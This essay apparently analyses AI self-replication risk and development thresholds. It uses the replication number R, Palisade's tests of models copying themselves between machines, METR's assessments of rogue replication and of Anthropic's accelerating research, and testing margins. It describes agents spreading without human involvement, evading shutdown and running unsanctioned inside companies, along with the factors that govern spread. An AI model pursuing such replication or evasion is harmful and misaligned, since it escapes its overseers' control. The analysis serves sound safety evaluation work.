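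Harm can begin below R = 1 and keeps growing above it. The average outbreak totals two copies at R = 0.5 and 100 at R = 0.99. Just above 1, most outbreaks that start from one copy still fail, and the others grow slowly. The supply of machines also limits how far an outbreak spreads. In a simple epidemic model where an agent can take over each machine only once, an outbreak that gets going reaches about 18% of suitable machines at R = 1.1 and 80% at R = 2. R = 1 is still a real threshold, because below it an outbreak ends without anyone intervening.

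### What R depends on

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defined rogue replication as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade the shutdown of those resources. An agent copies itself faster if it is better at acquiring machines, and each copy has longer to make more if it can keep its machines. In the simplest model, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is the success rate per try multiplied by the number of tries a copy gets before shutdown.

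In Palisade's chain tests, where each copy tried to make the next, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 19% of the time at the first target, then 9% and 6% at the next two, excluding refusals. Each agent faced a single target, so these rates are also the values of R in the test. At these rates, a copy would need about 5, 11 or 16 tries, respectively, to produce one successor on average.

The falling rates are little evidence that copies get worse with each generation, because each target had a different kind of weakness and the 95% intervals are wide (10–33%, 5–15% and 3–13%). The model also refused 327 of 421 runs at the third target but none at the second, and counting those refusals as failures lowers the third target's success rate to 1%.

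In most of these runs, the researchers' software restarted the agent for each new target. When copies had to launch the next agent themselves, Palisade recorded 2 successes in 32 runs with the same model and 1 in 16 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human involvement after the first instruction. One completed chain shows that such spread is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

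The number of tries per copy is much harder to estimate than the success rate. Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and it cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. The table assumes that each copy survives for ten days and tries once to replicate to every suitable target it finds.

| A copy finds a suitable target every | Tries in ten days | R at 6% success | R at 19% success |
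|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 240 | 14 | 46 |
| Day | 10 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Week | 1.4 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Palisade thinks finding targets is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A target must have a powerful enough graphics processor and enough storage, and be reachable and vulnerable. Few servers on the internet meet even the hardware requirement today, although models that need less hardware are improving and more companies are installing powerful graphics processors. The agents already knew which machine to attack, so the tests don't measure how long the search would take.

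Defenders can lower R by detecting copies sooner, even if each attack remains just as likely to succeed. If a copy finds one target a day and succeeds 19% of the time, detecting it after two days instead of ten reduces R from 1.9 to about 0.4. Replication leaves signs such as large file transfers and heavy processor use, but Palisade notes that both are routine on machines that run AI models.

An agent could also rent machines. According to Palisade, a machine that can run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A copy that earns less than this runs out of money, while one that earns twice this amount can pay for a second copy. R then passes 1 roughly when running an agent becomes profitable, even if no agent can break into other machines.

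METR judged in November 2025 that models OpenAI developed over the next six months were very unlikely to manage rogue replication, because they would have to protect their resources from police and fraud-prevention teams. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was less reassuring about a related danger, groups of agents running inside AI companies without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small groups like this, but not made them highly robust against security measures. METR expected agents to become able to make such groups substantially more robust within months. More robust copies would have more time to replicate, so R could rise even if the success rate per try stayed the same.

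### How far a model can move between two tests

If a developer tests for a dangerous ability every six months, the time horizon doubles 1.7 times between tests at the November pace. The table compares the average over many tasks with a single task. The average is calculated with a slope of 0.8, and the single-task figures with Zhao's model and the range of estimates for recent models from METR's repeated runs.

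| Success rate at the first test | Six months later, average over many tasks | Six months later, single task |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 71–89% |
| 20% | 39% | 83–94% |

Success on Palisade's end-to-end test rose from 16% with Opus 4.5 to 81% with Opus 4.6 in about three months. A developer that tested every six months could have missed Opus 4.5 and seen the rate go from Opus 4's 6% straight to 81%.

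Even the slower curve can cross the replication threshold between one test and the next. If each copy gets ten tries, an increase in the success rate from 5% to 12% raises R from 0.5 to about 1.2, and the chance that one copy starts a lasting spread goes from zero to over a quarter. With two tries per copy, R would stay far below 1. Palisade's jump would cross the threshold even with two tries, raising R from 0.3 to 1.6.

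Real targets vary, so average success across them should rise more gradually than success on Palisade's single web application. But every target requires getting an answer from the copied model, the stage that improved most between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Improvement at that stage raises success on all targets at once, so variety among them does little to smooth the increase.

### Red lines in statements and company policies

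In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines for AI. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

The statement describes an ability but sets no success rate or test conditions. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself without assistance, although researchers had approved the experiment and prepared easy targets. Someone could reasonably say that models have crossed the line, or that they will cross it only when they can do the same against real defences. Developers can't test for a red line like this until someone defines what counts as being able to replicate.

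Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight in their policies. According to Palisade's May 2026 account, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that did not require those safeguards, and version 3.0 in 2026 removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework to a research category, so replication results no longer decide whether a model can be released.

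These changes came as measured success was rising quickly. They may be defensible if replication is dangerous mainly when combined with other abilities, but they leave no agreed level of R or end-to-end success at which either company must act.

Both companies still have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI, for example, said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement.

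### Anthropic's line at doubled progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a number on a continuous scale. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating that research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

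METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 put Anthropic close to this line. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff reached their estimate after spending more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

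Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The line at 2 is well within the range of uncertainty, so the public data aren't enough to establish when, or even whether, Anthropic crossed it.

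The second condition is also uncertain. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

People who saw much the same evidence described it differently. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment,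 thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The estimates also rose as more data became available. Mowshowitz lists a figure of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 from that for a Haiku model, and 1.9 with unreleased models included. At least the last increase came from changing which models were counted, so the series is not evidence of a speed-up from 1.5 to 1.9 within a few weeks.

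A model can cross an early warning threshold without being dangerous, because the warning should come before the danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

R = 1 has a mathematical meaning, but nothing is known to change at exactly twice the old pace of progress. The speed-up required also depends on what is measured. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress through better software requires finding software improvements two to three times as fast, because computing power also contributes to progress. If research labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find,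 so Cotra puts the speed-up needed by now at about ten times, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

A year earlier, METR had named AI that speeds up researchers more than tenfold as a precursor to AI takeover, and a factor of ten is close to that level. An evaluator watching overall progress would see this tenfold change in research labour as a modest-looking doubling.

AI progress could have its own threshold, similar to R = 1, if each improvement brought the next one sooner despite the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If such a runaway process exists, there is no particular reason to expect it to begin at a factor of two.

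### Safety margins and how often to test

A developer needs enough warning to cover both the interval between tests and the time it takes to put safeguards in place. If it tests every three months and needs another three for the safeguards, a model can improve for up to six months after the last reassuring result. The table shows the success rate at which the developer should start preparing if its red line is 50%. The single-task row uses the slower estimate from Zhao's model, in which log-odds rise fastest while success is still rare.

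| Pace of improvement | Log-odds per month | Alarm with six months' warning | Alarm with one month's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many tasks | 0.15 | 28% | 46% |
| Single task, slower estimate | varies | 0.2% | 37% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on Palisade's test | 1.0 | 0.2% | 27% |

For harms that follow the average curve, testing every three months and starting to prepare at a success rate of about 28% would be enough. For a single task, at either pace in the table, an alarm at 0.2% would not work, because an evaluator would need more than 1,000 runs to have a good chance of seeing one success. The developer would have to prepare safeguards in advance and test its models, including unreleased ones, roughly every month. Results for separate stages would also help, as they did on Palisade's test, where 70% of Opus 4.5 runs reached the last stage.

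Harms that need only one success in many tries require an even earlier alarm. If the red line is a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries, it corresponds to a 0.7% success rate per try. Giving six months' warning at the average pace lowers the alarm threshold to about 0.3%. Evaluators can't measure rates this low directly with the ten or so runs they usually make, so they have to extrapolate from easier tasks or from partial progress.

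For replication, uncertainty about R matters more than the testing interval. If we don't know whether a copy would get 10 tries or 100, R could reach 1 at a success rate of either 10% or 1%. That difference equals about 16 months of progress on the average curve. Measuring how fast agents find suitable machines and how fast defenders find agents could therefore improve the warning more than another round of copying tests.

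METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a margin can work. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected OpenAI's models six months ahead, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was already using similar models internally before release, and took a value near the top of the projected range. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured one. Most other projection methods also stayed below 20 hours, a horizon METR considered too short for a model to pose a catastrophic risk through rogue replication or automated research.

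A fivefold margin covers more than six months of growth even at the faster pace of November 2026. It still left little room when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, though on a newer set of tasks. METR also warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend, and a margin based on past growth would not cover such a break.

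### Fixed lines and graded responses

Fixed lines are most useful when a company has reasons to delay stronger safeguards, which cost money and can postpone a release. A company that judges each small increase on its own can always decide that the latest one makes little difference. A number set in advance limits that freedom. The argument over whether Anthropic's speed-up was just below two or about two was possible only because the company had committed to a number.

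Outside judgement is also less independent than it may look. METR's Frontier Risk Report discloses that any of the four companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without public notice, and that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation may find it easier to report that a result is above a published line than to argue that a gradual rise has become unacceptable.

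But a fixed red line can make models below it seem safer than they are. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the argument in Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research, and recommended reporting more leading indicators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow the improvement of its models so that safety measures could catch up, without waiting for Anthropic to declare its threshold met, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

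Graded responses suit harms that grow with each success, since every added safeguard prevents some damage at any success rate. They also suit replication while R is below 1 but uncertain. As success rates rise, a company could detect intrusions faster, tighten checks on who rents powerful machines, and restrict access to its own models' weights. Each measure reduces either the number of tries or the chance that one succeeds.

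There is also a strong case for setting a fixed line for replication well below R = 1. Once an outbreak has spread across many owners and countries, defenders have to find every copy, and reducing R below 1 only makes the remaining copies die out gradually. With 10,000 copies and R at 0.9, getting down to one copy would take about 87 generations. If R had been reduced to 0.9 beforehand, an outbreak starting from a single copy would have been limited to about ten copies on average.
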